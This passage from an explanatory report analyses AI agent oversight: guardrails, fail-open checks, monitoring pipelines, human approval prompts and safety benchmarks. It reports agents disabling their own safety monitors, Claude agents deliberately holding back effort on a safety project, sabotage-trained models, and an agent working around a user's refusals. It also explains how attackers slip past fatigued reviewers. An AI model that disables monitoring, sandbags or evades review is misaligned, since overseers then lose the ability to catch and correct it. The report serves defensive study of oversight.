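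In practice, optimisers work in rounds, and over several rounds the problem came back even with neutral instructions. The loop scored a harness by the share of games with no remaining failure. If all the moves are legal, that score is 12 out of 12 with or without the useless guardrail, so a loop that keeps any change that doesn't lower the score will accept it. Removing the guardrail later doesn't raise the score, so the score never gives a reason to remove it. After one round, 1 of the 60 harnesses had the guardrail, and after four rounds 11 did.

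A stricter loop, which keeps only changes that raise the score, rejects the guardrail if the optimiser proposes it alone. But in 2 of 60 runs on logs with some real failures, the optimiser proposed the guardrail together with two useful fixes. The fixes raised the score from 8 to 12, so the loop kept all three changes.

Wang and colleagues calculate that in each round, about 5% of the harnesses that lacked the guardrail gained it. At a constant rate, 64% of harnesses would have it after 20 rounds. But the rate probably varies by model and round, because two of the five models accounted for 10 of the 11 cases, and seven of the 11 appeared in the second round. The other models might never add it.

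The guardrail stayed in place partly because the loop could add components but never delete them. When the researchers gave the optimiser a second pass in which it could delete components, it removed the useless guardrail 88% of the time. The score still didn't reward removing it, so the deletions came from the models' own tendency to keep the harness tidy.

The most effective remedy was a rule that the loop accepts a guardrail only if the optimiser cites a game in which the guardrail would have prevented a real failure. Under this rule, none of the 60 harnesses acquired the useless guardrail, and all 60 still got both useful fixes. A few lines of code were enough to verify a cited failure in the toy game, but with a real agent, somebody would have to check the cited run or replay it.

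Applied literally, the rule would also reject guardrails against harm that hasn't happened yet. The online shop has good reason to block queries to its customer database before the first leak, and a guardrail that has never blocked anything may be there to prevent a rare disaster. A better standard is to require proof that the violation can happen. The shop can show that an agent without the guardrail can query the database, but nobody could get the board game to produce a castling move.

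### When the check itself breaks

A check can crash or take too long to return a result. The harness then either lets the waiting action through, which is called failing open, or blocks it, which is called failing closed.

Failing open can account for most of what gets past an otherwise good guardrail. Suppose the shop's guardrail catches 99% of forbidden queries when it runs but times out on 2% of calls. If it fails open, it misses 1% of the 98% it examines and all of the remaining 2%, or about 3% in total. Two thirds of the misses then come from timeouts. Even a perfect classifier would still miss 2%, and a test that counted only completed checks would show a 99% catch rate. The real miss rate may be higher, because long and complicated requests are more likely to cause timeouts, and an attacker may be able to choose such requests.

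If the same guardrail fails closed, no forbidden query gets through because of a timeout, but 2% of legitimate calls fail too. An agent that makes 50 calls in a task would then hit at least one false block in about 64% of its tasks. Most of the blocked calls would go through on a retry if the timeouts were brief, but a longer outage would stop all work. These interruptions put pressure on engineers to turn the guardrail off, which is worse than letting it fail open occasionally. A sensible compromise is to choose between failing open and failing closed based on what the action could do. While the guardrail is down, the shop can let the agent read a public product page but refuse anything that touches customer records or deletes data.

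A safeguard that fails open without leaving a record is especially dangerous because the failure is hard to notice. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a document that Anthropic published in August 2026, describes a classifier meant to catch dangerous biological requests that did not run for about 11 months on a system that collected feedback from contractors. The system held 133 million conversations with about 50,000 people. An engineer's setting, intended for internal testing, had turned off both blocking and logging, so the missing flags looked the same as an absence of dangerous requests. Anthropic later used another model to scan the stored conversations, and staff read 62 that it had flagged. They found no case in which the model had given an attacker practical help. The failure apparently caused no harm, but Anthropic learned that only from the later search.

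The commentary recommends keeping logging on whether or not blocking is enabled, and comparing the number of requests that enter a system with the number of checks completed. If the shop's harness ran 10,000 tool calls and the guardrail returned 9,800 verdicts, 200 calls went unchecked. A log that records only violations would not show those missing checks. Engineers can also occasionally send a planted violation through the system to test whether it triggers the alarm.

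A check can run correctly but become out of date before the action ends. For example, a robot may get permission to cross an empty room, and then somebody walks in. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) simulated cases in which conditions changed during an approved action. With no oversight during the action, the robot always continued unsafely. Adding a component that monitored the action cut this to 22.2%. The other guardrails in the comparison were just as good at blocking forbidden actions in advance, but they detected none of the later changes. These results come from the researchers' own simulator, and a real robot's sensors might detect more or less. Software agents have the same weakness whenever a long job is checked only at the start.

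### From a harmful action to a response

A monitor that only reviews activity has no power to stop it. For that, several things have to happen in order, and each depends on the one before. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, divide the assessment of monitoring into coverage, accuracy, and escalation and review. Separating a timely response from the review gives a chain of four links:

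P(stopped) = P(covered) × P(flagged, given covered) × P(reviewed, given flagged) × P(stopped in time, given reviewed)

Suppose the shop monitors 85% of its agent's harmful actions, and the monitor flags 95% of those. Of the flagged actions, 60% reach a person, who stops 80% of them in time. The table shows what happens to 10,000 harmful actions at each step.

| Link | Probability | Actions remaining | Actions lost at this link |
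|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the action passes through the monitor | 0.85 | 8,500 | 1,500 |
| Detection: the monitor flags it | 0.95 | 8,075 | 425 |
| Escalation: a person reviews the flag | 0.60 | 4,845 | 3,230 |
| Action in time: the person stops it before the harm | 0.80 | 3,876 | 969 |

The shop stops about 39% of harmful actions, although its monitor is 95% accurate. A perfect monitor would raise that only to 41%. If 90% of flags reached a reviewer instead of 60%, the shop would stop 58%. Improving the monitor would therefore help least here, though developers tend to focus on it because it is the interesting part to build.

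Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is conditional on the earlier links. Coverage is easy to get wrong because companies measure it as a share of all activity, while the formula should use the share of harmful activity. If the shop monitors 85% of what its agent does, but harmful actions are twice as common in the other 15%, then it monitors only 74% of the harmful ones, and the total falls from 39% to 34%.

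A similar problem arises with reviewers, who may stop nearly every blatant attack in an exercise and still dismiss the ambiguous cases that make up most of a monitor's flags. For this formula, the shop needs to know how reviewers handle the cases the monitor actually sends them, not their success rate in the exercise.

Repeated misbehaviour gives the monitor more chances to stop an agent. If an agent takes five harmful actions and each has an independent 39% chance of being stopped, the shop will stop at least one about 91% of the time. But coverage usually applies to a whole run or a whole type of software, so an agent that is unmonitored for one action is probably unmonitored for all five. If coverage is all or nothing in this way, the chance of stopping at least one is 81%, and further actions cannot raise it above 85%.

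The chain also leaves out some benefits of monitoring. A company that discovers a harmful action a week late can still correct the model and repair some of the damage. The shop might recover a deleted table from a backup, for example, but it couldn't take back customer records that had reached a stranger.

### What developers disclose about each link

AI companies have published little about how they monitor the agents they use for their own work. When GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, examined this monitoring, its researchers knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about how they review such agents' actions afterwards. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* concludes that outsiders cannot judge the overall effectiveness of either company's monitoring from what the company has published.

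Its first recommendation is that companies report what fraction of model outputs they monitor, separately for each type of deployment. A single figure can be misleading. Blockchain News reported that OpenAI put its monitoring coverage above 99.9% in a March 2026 account of how it monitors its internal coding agents. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in October 2026 that roughly 75% to 94% of one class of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, compared with 99.2% for its internal Codex coding agents. The two accounts may not conflict, as they describe different periods and partly different traffic. But anyone who applied the coding-agent figure to the other class would have overestimated its coverage.

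If we replace the shop's 85% with METR's range and leave the other links unchanged, the chain stops between 34% and 43% of harmful actions. Even this is generous, because traffic eligible for monitoring may still go unreviewed. But the estimate is already somewhat dated. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) explains that the METR exercise assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July and left out changes in progress. OpenAI has since said that it monitors the full activity of GPT-6 Astra and similar models inside the company, including their written reasoning.

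Agents can also change how much of their own activity is monitored. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had disabled or weakened monitoring and that several others had launched software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). This is a particular problem because the unmonitored activity is no longer a random sample. OpenAI has no satisfying explanation yet but suggests that the agents may only have been too persistent in finishing their tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent that turns off a monitor because it misread an instruction leaves the same gap as one that does it to avoid being caught.

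Both companies publish some evidence of how well their monitors detect misbehaviour. Anthropic writes transcripts of attacks that a misaligned model might carry out and reports how often its monitors flag them. This measures detection directly, but as GovAI points out, it is informative only if the invented attacks resemble real ones. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which is much less informative. Suppose agents misbehave in 100 runs and employees notice the 10 most blatant. A monitor that catches those 10 and only 20 of the other 90 would have a perfect record by OpenAI's measure but a true detection rate of 30%.

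Some misbehaviour also gives a monitor very little to detect. An agent that holds back effort may never make a forbidden tool call, and its poor results can look like an honest failure. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes one such case, in which Claude agents working on a safety project shared a notebook. One agent objected to part of the task, wrote that it would stop looking for new techniques, and only refined old ones. Others read this and did the same. The automatic scores looked normal, and the researchers found out three days later, when someone thought progress was slow and opened the notebook. Monitoring more of the agents' text would have been enough to catch this, because they had written their decision plainly, but it wouldn't help with an agent that kept its reasons to itself.

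Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag an invented attack, but not how often a flagged transcript reaches a reviewer. Later filters can discard the transcript before anyone reads it. In the shop's example, a published detection rate of 95% would be accurate, but only 57% of the monitored attacks would reach a reviewer. GovAI asks companies to report the share of invented attacks that reach a reviewer and the share of those that the reviewer escalates.

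Companies have to filter heavily to keep the number of alerts small enough for people to review. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a system that reviewed tens of millions of agent interactions and sent people about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or fewer than one per 10,000 interactions, which a small team can handle. But we can't tell from the number of alerts whether the agents rarely misbehaved or the filters removed most of the evidence. Reviewing a random sample of discarded cases would help distinguish these explanations, though the sample would need to be large to find anything rare.

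Some evidence suggests that people notice things in this material that automatic review misses. In an exercise with three models built to commit sabotage, Anthropic found that its automated auditing agent identified only one by itself. A human auditor found the evidence against the other two by reading the transcripts that scored highest for worrying behaviour. Three models are too few to estimate how often this happens. But the scores had ranked useful transcripts near the top even where the automated audit reached no conclusion from them, so a pipeline that forwards only the audit's conclusions would have missed two of the three models.

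GovAI also asks companies to report how long it takes to detect an attack. Articles about OpenAI's system called it "real-time", but according to Blockchain News it reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of their ending. That would be soon enough to catch sabotage that takes weeks to affect a research project, but too late to stop an agent that can wipe a database in seconds.

Detection time also leaves out the delay between flagging a run and stopping it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report of a run that the monitor flagged within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes after that, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours later. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds would take about 900 more steps in that time. The run would still count as a success by the measures companies are most likely to publish, which are how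 quickly the monitor flags a run and how quickly a person starts reviewing it. A company could shorten the delay by having the software automatically pause a flagged run until someone has looked at it. Wrong flags would interrupt legitimate work, but a paused run can resume, and asking a person to approve every action would interrupt far more runs.

Companies could publish most of these figures themselves, but outsiders would still have to trust them. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that independent evaluators work inside the companies continuously, with access like that of employees, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The evaluators would examine whether monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they flag harmful behaviour reliably, and what happens to the flags. In METR's first assessment of this kind, at Anthropic in March 2026, one person tested part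 of the company's monitoring for three weeks and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such evaluators.

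## Does asking a person to approve actions constrain an agent?

An approval prompt lets a person stop an action before it happens, unlike a monitor that reviews activity afterwards. But it constrains the agent only if people refuse the right requests, and the best evidence suggests that they mostly don't. In the largest experiment with a planted dangerous command, 86% of testers approved it.

### What the reviewer has to notice

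*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 commercial and open-source agent systems ask for approval while the agent works. Claude Code originally asked by default before running a command or modifying a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The user can allow the action, refuse it, or tell the software not to ask again about similar actions.

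For shell commands, which can run any program on the computer, the harness usually decides whether to ask the user by comparing the command's text with a list of patterns. If it asks, the prompt shows the user that text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the text often doesn't reveal what the command will do. In its example, an agent builds a project that depends on a malicious package. The prompt shows an ordinary build command, but the package's script reads the user's login key and changes the computer's settings. A user who reads the whole prompt will still approve it, unless they also open the scripts that the command runs.

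For human approval to prevent a harmful action, the action has to trigger a prompt, the prompt has to contain some sign of the harm, and the user has to spot the sign and refuse. The agent must then not reach the same result another way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from the coding agent Codex. The agent stopped asking but carried on working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

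### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, such as a wiped drive or a leaked password. The rest demonstrate an attack or point out a weakness. Inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to make an informed decision. Six reports involved both.

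In most of the 105 cases, therefore, nobody reviewed the action, so they provide little evidence of how well people judge the prompts they do see. Zhong and colleagues also blame the prompts for this lack of review, because a session can produce hundreds of them and users turn them off to get any work done.

These reports over-represent failures, as news stories about deleted databases do. They also can't show that automatic approval is riskier than manual approval. Automatic approval was involved in 28% of the reports, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. We would therefore expect a share of roughly 28% even if automatic approval made no difference. The comparison is crude because the reports cover 13 tools and some probably don't mention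 the setting.

As a remedy, Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that prompts the user about the files an agent touches, whichever command it uses, and holds back changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user decisions per task with this system and 0.9 without it, with about the same success rate. But a program stood in for the user and chose "allow" every time, so the experiment shows that people would see fewer prompts but did not test whether they would judge them any better.

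### Why asking more often can catch less

Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that a reviewer's attention is limited. Every harmless request that a guardrail passes to the reviewer uses up attention that a dangerous request may need later, so a guardrail that passes on more requests can stop fewer dangerous ones.

In Turan's model, the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous request is

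r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of requests reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous request among the first 25. The probability then falls by 2 percentage points with each request, until it settles at 20% after 65.

Suppose the online shop's agent makes 100 requests, of which 10 are dangerous and evenly spread. If the guardrail sends all 100 to this reviewer, the reviewer catches five or six of the dangerous ones. If it sends only the 25 that look riskiest, and eight of those are dangerous, the reviewer catches all eight.

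This result requires both a reviewer who tires and a guardrail that is good at picking out risky requests. If the guardrail chose 25 requests at random, they would include two or three dangerous ones, and the reviewer could catch no more than that. A tired reviewer in this model still catches 20%, so a guardrail that can't distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones always does better by sending the reviewer more requests.

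Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions that a combination of fixed rules and a language model had scored for risk.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to pass on | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when passing on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. When the reviewer could check 25 actions and the guardrail sent them 88% of the harmless ones, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When the guardrail sent only 26%, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer began to miss anything.

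These results come from a modelled reviewer, not from data about people. Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has yet fitted to real reviewers of agent actions. The modelled reviewer also never recovers after a break. Two thirds of the test actions were dangerous by Turan's labels, far more than in ordinary work, so the percentages in the table aren't forecasts. The argument does show that asking a person to approve every action isn't necessarily the safest setting.

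### Approval rates and planted commands

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this to suggest that many people approve by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone can't establish it, because most requests are probably harmless and deserve approval.

Suppose an employee reviews 1,000 requests from an agent, and five are harmful. An employee who refuses only those five has an approval rate of 99.5%, and one who approves everything has a rate of 100%. A third who refuses 30 harmless requests but approves all five harmful ones has a rate of 97%. The third employee has the lowest approval rate but stops no more harmful requests than the one who approves everything, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether review stops harmful actions.

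Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of permission requests. This difference doesn't show whether asking for approval constrains the agent either, because a plan gives people more to disagree with. Someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different design.

Changes in the approval rate are a little more informative. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by agents. The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience, while approval of changes written by humans fell in the same projects. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. This looks like declining scrutiny, but reviewers could also have learned which tasks to give an agent and so received better code. Also, a bad code change can still be fixed after approval, whereas many commands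 can't be undone.

Measuring whether human approval constrains an agent requires planting requests that are known to be bad and counting how often people refuse them (a form of positive control). Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

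This figure also allows a rough estimate of how much an approval shows about a command's safety. If the testers refused harmless requests 3% of the time, the rate at which real users refuse requests in general, they would approve 97% of harmless commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.1, so the shop can infer almost nothing about whether a command was safe from a person's approval.

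Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That fits the fatigue argument, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start. Fatigue is the smaller part of the problem, though, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, whereas Turan's model assumes a reviewer who starts out perfect.

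Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a classifier check each action instead of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, though the programmer Simon Willison notes that this still leaves 11% missed. Testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so blocking every command that either one rejected would have caught only 89.6%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier each rejected in the experiment.

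Anthropic published the study in support of making auto mode the default, and the testers were not risking their own files. Developers working on their own projects may be more careful than the testers, or less careful because nobody is evaluating them.

People do much better when they expect trouble, but they still miss many threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Over more than 40,000 runs, players missed about a third of the threats, though the game had told them to look for threats. They missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, but 35% of those that reached outside the project, for instance to read stored passwords. They approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time, although the log above the prompt showed that it sent data to an outside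 server.

Players were also overcautious, blocking a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time. About 34% of the game's commands were threats, so suspicion was justified far more often than it would be at work. The players' results may differ from those of Anthropic's testers partly because the commands and the people were different. Still, the contrast suggests that many people can recognise a dangerous command but aren't looking for one on an ordinary day.

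### What developers say they do

Salerno and colleagues followed their 18 interviews with a survey, in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely (76.6%), and nearly all said they are more willing to grant read-only access (98.1%). But read-only access is enough for an agent to obtain a password. Most respondents said they would never grant access to sensitive data, but they can only keep to that if they notice which file the agent is requesting.

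Developers who carefully review their agent's code don't seem to take more care when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as running privileged commands and reading secrets. Of those who carefully review most or all of the code their agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Chance could easily explain the difference.

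Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. Awareness probably doesn't cause carelessness, and some unmeasured difference between the groups may explain the gap, but the result gives little reason to think that warning developers is enough.

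Both surveys rely on self-reports. Approving without close review is also sometimes reasonable, for example when the agent works on a disposable copy. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a harness that learns from past decisions shouldn't treat it as a standing preference.

### Rules that users write in advance

If people judge badly in the moment, they might do better by setting rules beforehand. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond them.

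One group approved or denied every action. A second group reviewed only the actions that a model did not let through automatically, which included all seven that overreached. Each member of a third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Approval rate when asked about overreach |
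|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model decides when to ask | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User-written rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

User-written rules blocked less than per-action approval, by 20.1 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked less than the model-based design, by 14.5 points, but that difference was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the results were similar without them.

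The main reason is that people avoided committing to "allow" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision to a later prompt, and then usually approved the action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 by hand. The firm rules did better, with "never" blocking 31 overreaching actions and "allow" letting through 15.

It is less clear why people who had written rules approved more when asked. They may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the danger, but the experiment can't test that. Fatigue is unlikely to be the reason, because the group with the most prompts blocked the most. But eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't refute Turan's argument about much longer sessions.

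Some of the approvals weren't mistakes. Yan counts anything outside the assigned task as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Nearly everyone allowed that call, and they may have welcomed it. Participants seem less likely to have welcomed the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, which 17 of the 29 people in the rules group who saw that prompt approved.

### Approving less and interrupting more

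Anthropic's study of real use gives a more optimistic account, in which experienced users replace approval with interruption. They approve everything automatically in more of their sessions, but they also interrupt more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters and doesn't require approving every action.

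The rise in interruptions shows that these users haven't stopped paying attention. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the change as small, and part of it may come from users correcting the agent in a different way. Users who approve each step can correct the agent by refusing one, but once they turn the prompts off, they have to interrupt it.

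The overall interruption rate mainly measures how people steer the work. Claude itself classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was to stop something dangerous, but those five cover only about two thirds of interruptions, so safety may be a reason for some of the rest.

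Interrupting also works only if the user notices in time, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Noticing too late matters most when the action can't be undone. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public API are irreversible. If the shop's agent had the same rate, a harness that asked only about irreversible actions would show four prompts in 500 calls, few enough for an employee to read properly. But the harness would have to recognise those four in advance, and irreversible actions can look harmless. For example, a command that reads a password file can leak the passwords permanently without changing anything on the computer.

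## Do safety benchmarks measure safety or something else?

Safety benchmarks often measure other things as well as safety. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models by a single number. Some benchmarks give high scores to agents that are too weak to do harm, and others mostly reward general knowledge. Some scores can support narrow claims about, for example, how readily a model carries out openly harmful requests, but no single score can measure overall safety.

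### Checking what a test measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for properties such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Safety cannot be observed directly either, so a benchmark has to score performance on particular tasks, which may also depend on things other than safety.

A test has convergent evidence for its validity when its results agree with those of other tests of the same property, and discriminant evidence when they don't agree with those of tests of different properties. Suppose the online shop writes a privacy test that scores how well an agent leaves customer records alone. It runs five agents on this test, another company's privacy test and a coding test. The table gives each agent's rank.

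| Agent | Shop's privacy test | Other privacy test | Coding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Researchers often compare such rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. The shop's test has a correlation of 0.8 with the other privacy test and −0.1 with the coding test, as the shop would hope. If the two figures were swapped, the shop would have reason to think it had written a second coding test. Five agents are too few to be sure, though, and two privacy tests can also correlate because they share a flaw.

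Many benchmark developers skip these checks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, so these figures may not fit safety tests exactly.

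Bean and colleagues advise developers to measure only the property of interest. If a task also needs another skill, they should test that skill separately so that it doesn't affect the model's score. For agents, the most important such skill is the ability to do the task at all.

### When failing to act counts as safety

In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 moments from real phone use when an agent's next action could cross a safety boundary. In one, the user has asked for a song and the app shows a page that requires a paid subscription. The agent can act safely by stopping to ask the user, act unsafely by tapping the subscribe button, or do neither, for example by leaving the page or tapping somewhere irrelevant.

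Nobody pays for a subscription if the agent asks the user, but nobody pays if it taps the wrong part of the screen either. A test that counts only harm gives both the same mark. Tang and colleagues therefore report a conditional safety rate, which leaves out the moments when the agent did neither:

conditional safety = safe actions / (safe actions + unsafe actions)

The table shows five of the eight agents tested, and all figures are percentages. The harmless rate is the share of moments without an unsafe action.

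| Agent | Safe | Unsafe | Neither | Harmless | Conditional safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 34.2 | 92.1 | 88.0 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 | 90.5 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0 | 10.4 | 27.6 | 89.6 | 85.7 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 37.3 | 24.6 | 38.2 | 75.4 | 60.3 |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 15.9 | 34.8 | 49.3 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

AutoGLM has the second-highest harmless rate of the eight agents, ahead of Gemini, but it took the safe action in only 19% of cases. Its score is high mainly because it usually did nothing relevant.

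The researchers also took the screenshots away from a group of agents in 200 of the cases. Unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, which raised the harmless rate from 87% to about 96%. By that measure, the agents became safer when they could no longer see the screen, but their safe actions also fell, from about 52% to 19%.

Across the eight agents, success on ordinary phone tasks correlated strongly with how often an agent took either a safe or an unsafe action (0.906), but only weakly with conditional safety (0.239). Tang and colleagues conclude that taking neither action mostly reflects limited ability, and that general ability doesn't reliably predict safe choices.

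The first conclusion is fairly well supported, because the correlation is still about 0.79 without AutoGLM, by far the weakest agent. The second conclusion depends heavily on AutoGLM, because leaving it out raises the correlation with conditional safety from 0.239 to about 0.71. Seven agents are too few to establish a link, but these results are weak evidence that ability and good judgement are unrelated.

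Conditional safety also compares agents on different sets of cases. AutoGLM acted in only 28.5% of cases, and these were probably the easier screens. Some failures to act do not come from inability. When the researchers changed the prompt to let agents act with less confirmation, Gemini failed to act in 46.5% of cases, up from 30.0%, although the underlying model was the same.

The online shop could easily make the wrong choice if it relies on a harmless rate. Suppose it gives two agents 100 tasks that each offer a chance to read customer records.

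| | Weak agent | Strong, careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which it gets far enough to choose | 20 | 95 |
| Tasks in which it reads customer records | 8 | 10 |
| Harmless rate | 92% | 90% |
| Conditional safety | 60% | 89% |

The weak agent scores higher on harmlessness, but it reads the records in 40% of the tasks in which it gets the chance. If an upgrade lets it reach the records as often as the strong agent does, without improving its judgement, it will read them in 38 tasks out of 100. The harmless rate is still accurate as a measure of this test, in which the weak agent exposed fewer records. The shop would be wrong only if it took the rate as evidence of good judgement or expected it to stay the same after an upgrade.

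One remedy is to check that the agent can do the work. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) pairs each risky coding task with a harmless version, called a capability twin, and drops the pair if the agent fails the twin. An agent then gets no credit for avoiding harm on a task it couldn't do. But the benchmark drops the pair even if the agent caused harm in the risky version, so the results can leave out damage done by a clumsy agent. They also don't distinguish an agent that refuses the harmless twin from one that can't complete it. The shop would therefore still want the raw number of harmful actions.

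Unusable output raises the same problem. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran the small model Llama 3.1 8B on 300 prompt-injection tests. It gave a valid output in only 116, and resisted the attack in 32% of those. Counting every invalid output as safe would have raised its score to 74%, while counting every one as a successful attack would have lowered it to 12%.

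Readers often can't tell how much of a safety score comes from an agent's inability to do the task. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 of 40 benchmarks report safety but not how much useful work the agents did.

### Safety scores and general ability

Weak models can look safe because they lack ability, but some tests favour strong models instead. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) popularised this concern. The title refers to presenting a general improvement in a model as progress on safety.

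They gave each of 26 chat models a general ability score based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The score was the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark results that captures the most variation between models (about 71% here). They then calculated this score's rank correlation with each safety benchmark, scoring every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer.

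| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks on safety training | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

On about half of the safety benchmarks examined, models' scores were closely correlated with their general ability. A developer could improve scores on those benchmarks just by training a larger model.

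A high correlation doesn't make a test invalid. More capable models may in fact repeat fewer misconceptions, which benefits users whatever the cause. The correlation matters when a developer cites the score as evidence of its safety work. Ren and colleagues also argue that researchers should focus on problems that won't be solved just by making models larger, which is a sensible reason to care about the correlation even when a test is valid.

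A test that has a strong negative correlation with general ability can still be measuring ability. The biosecurity test mostly tests knowledge and counts a low score as safe. General ability predicts its scores slightly better than it predicts TruthfulQA scores, but in the opposite direction.

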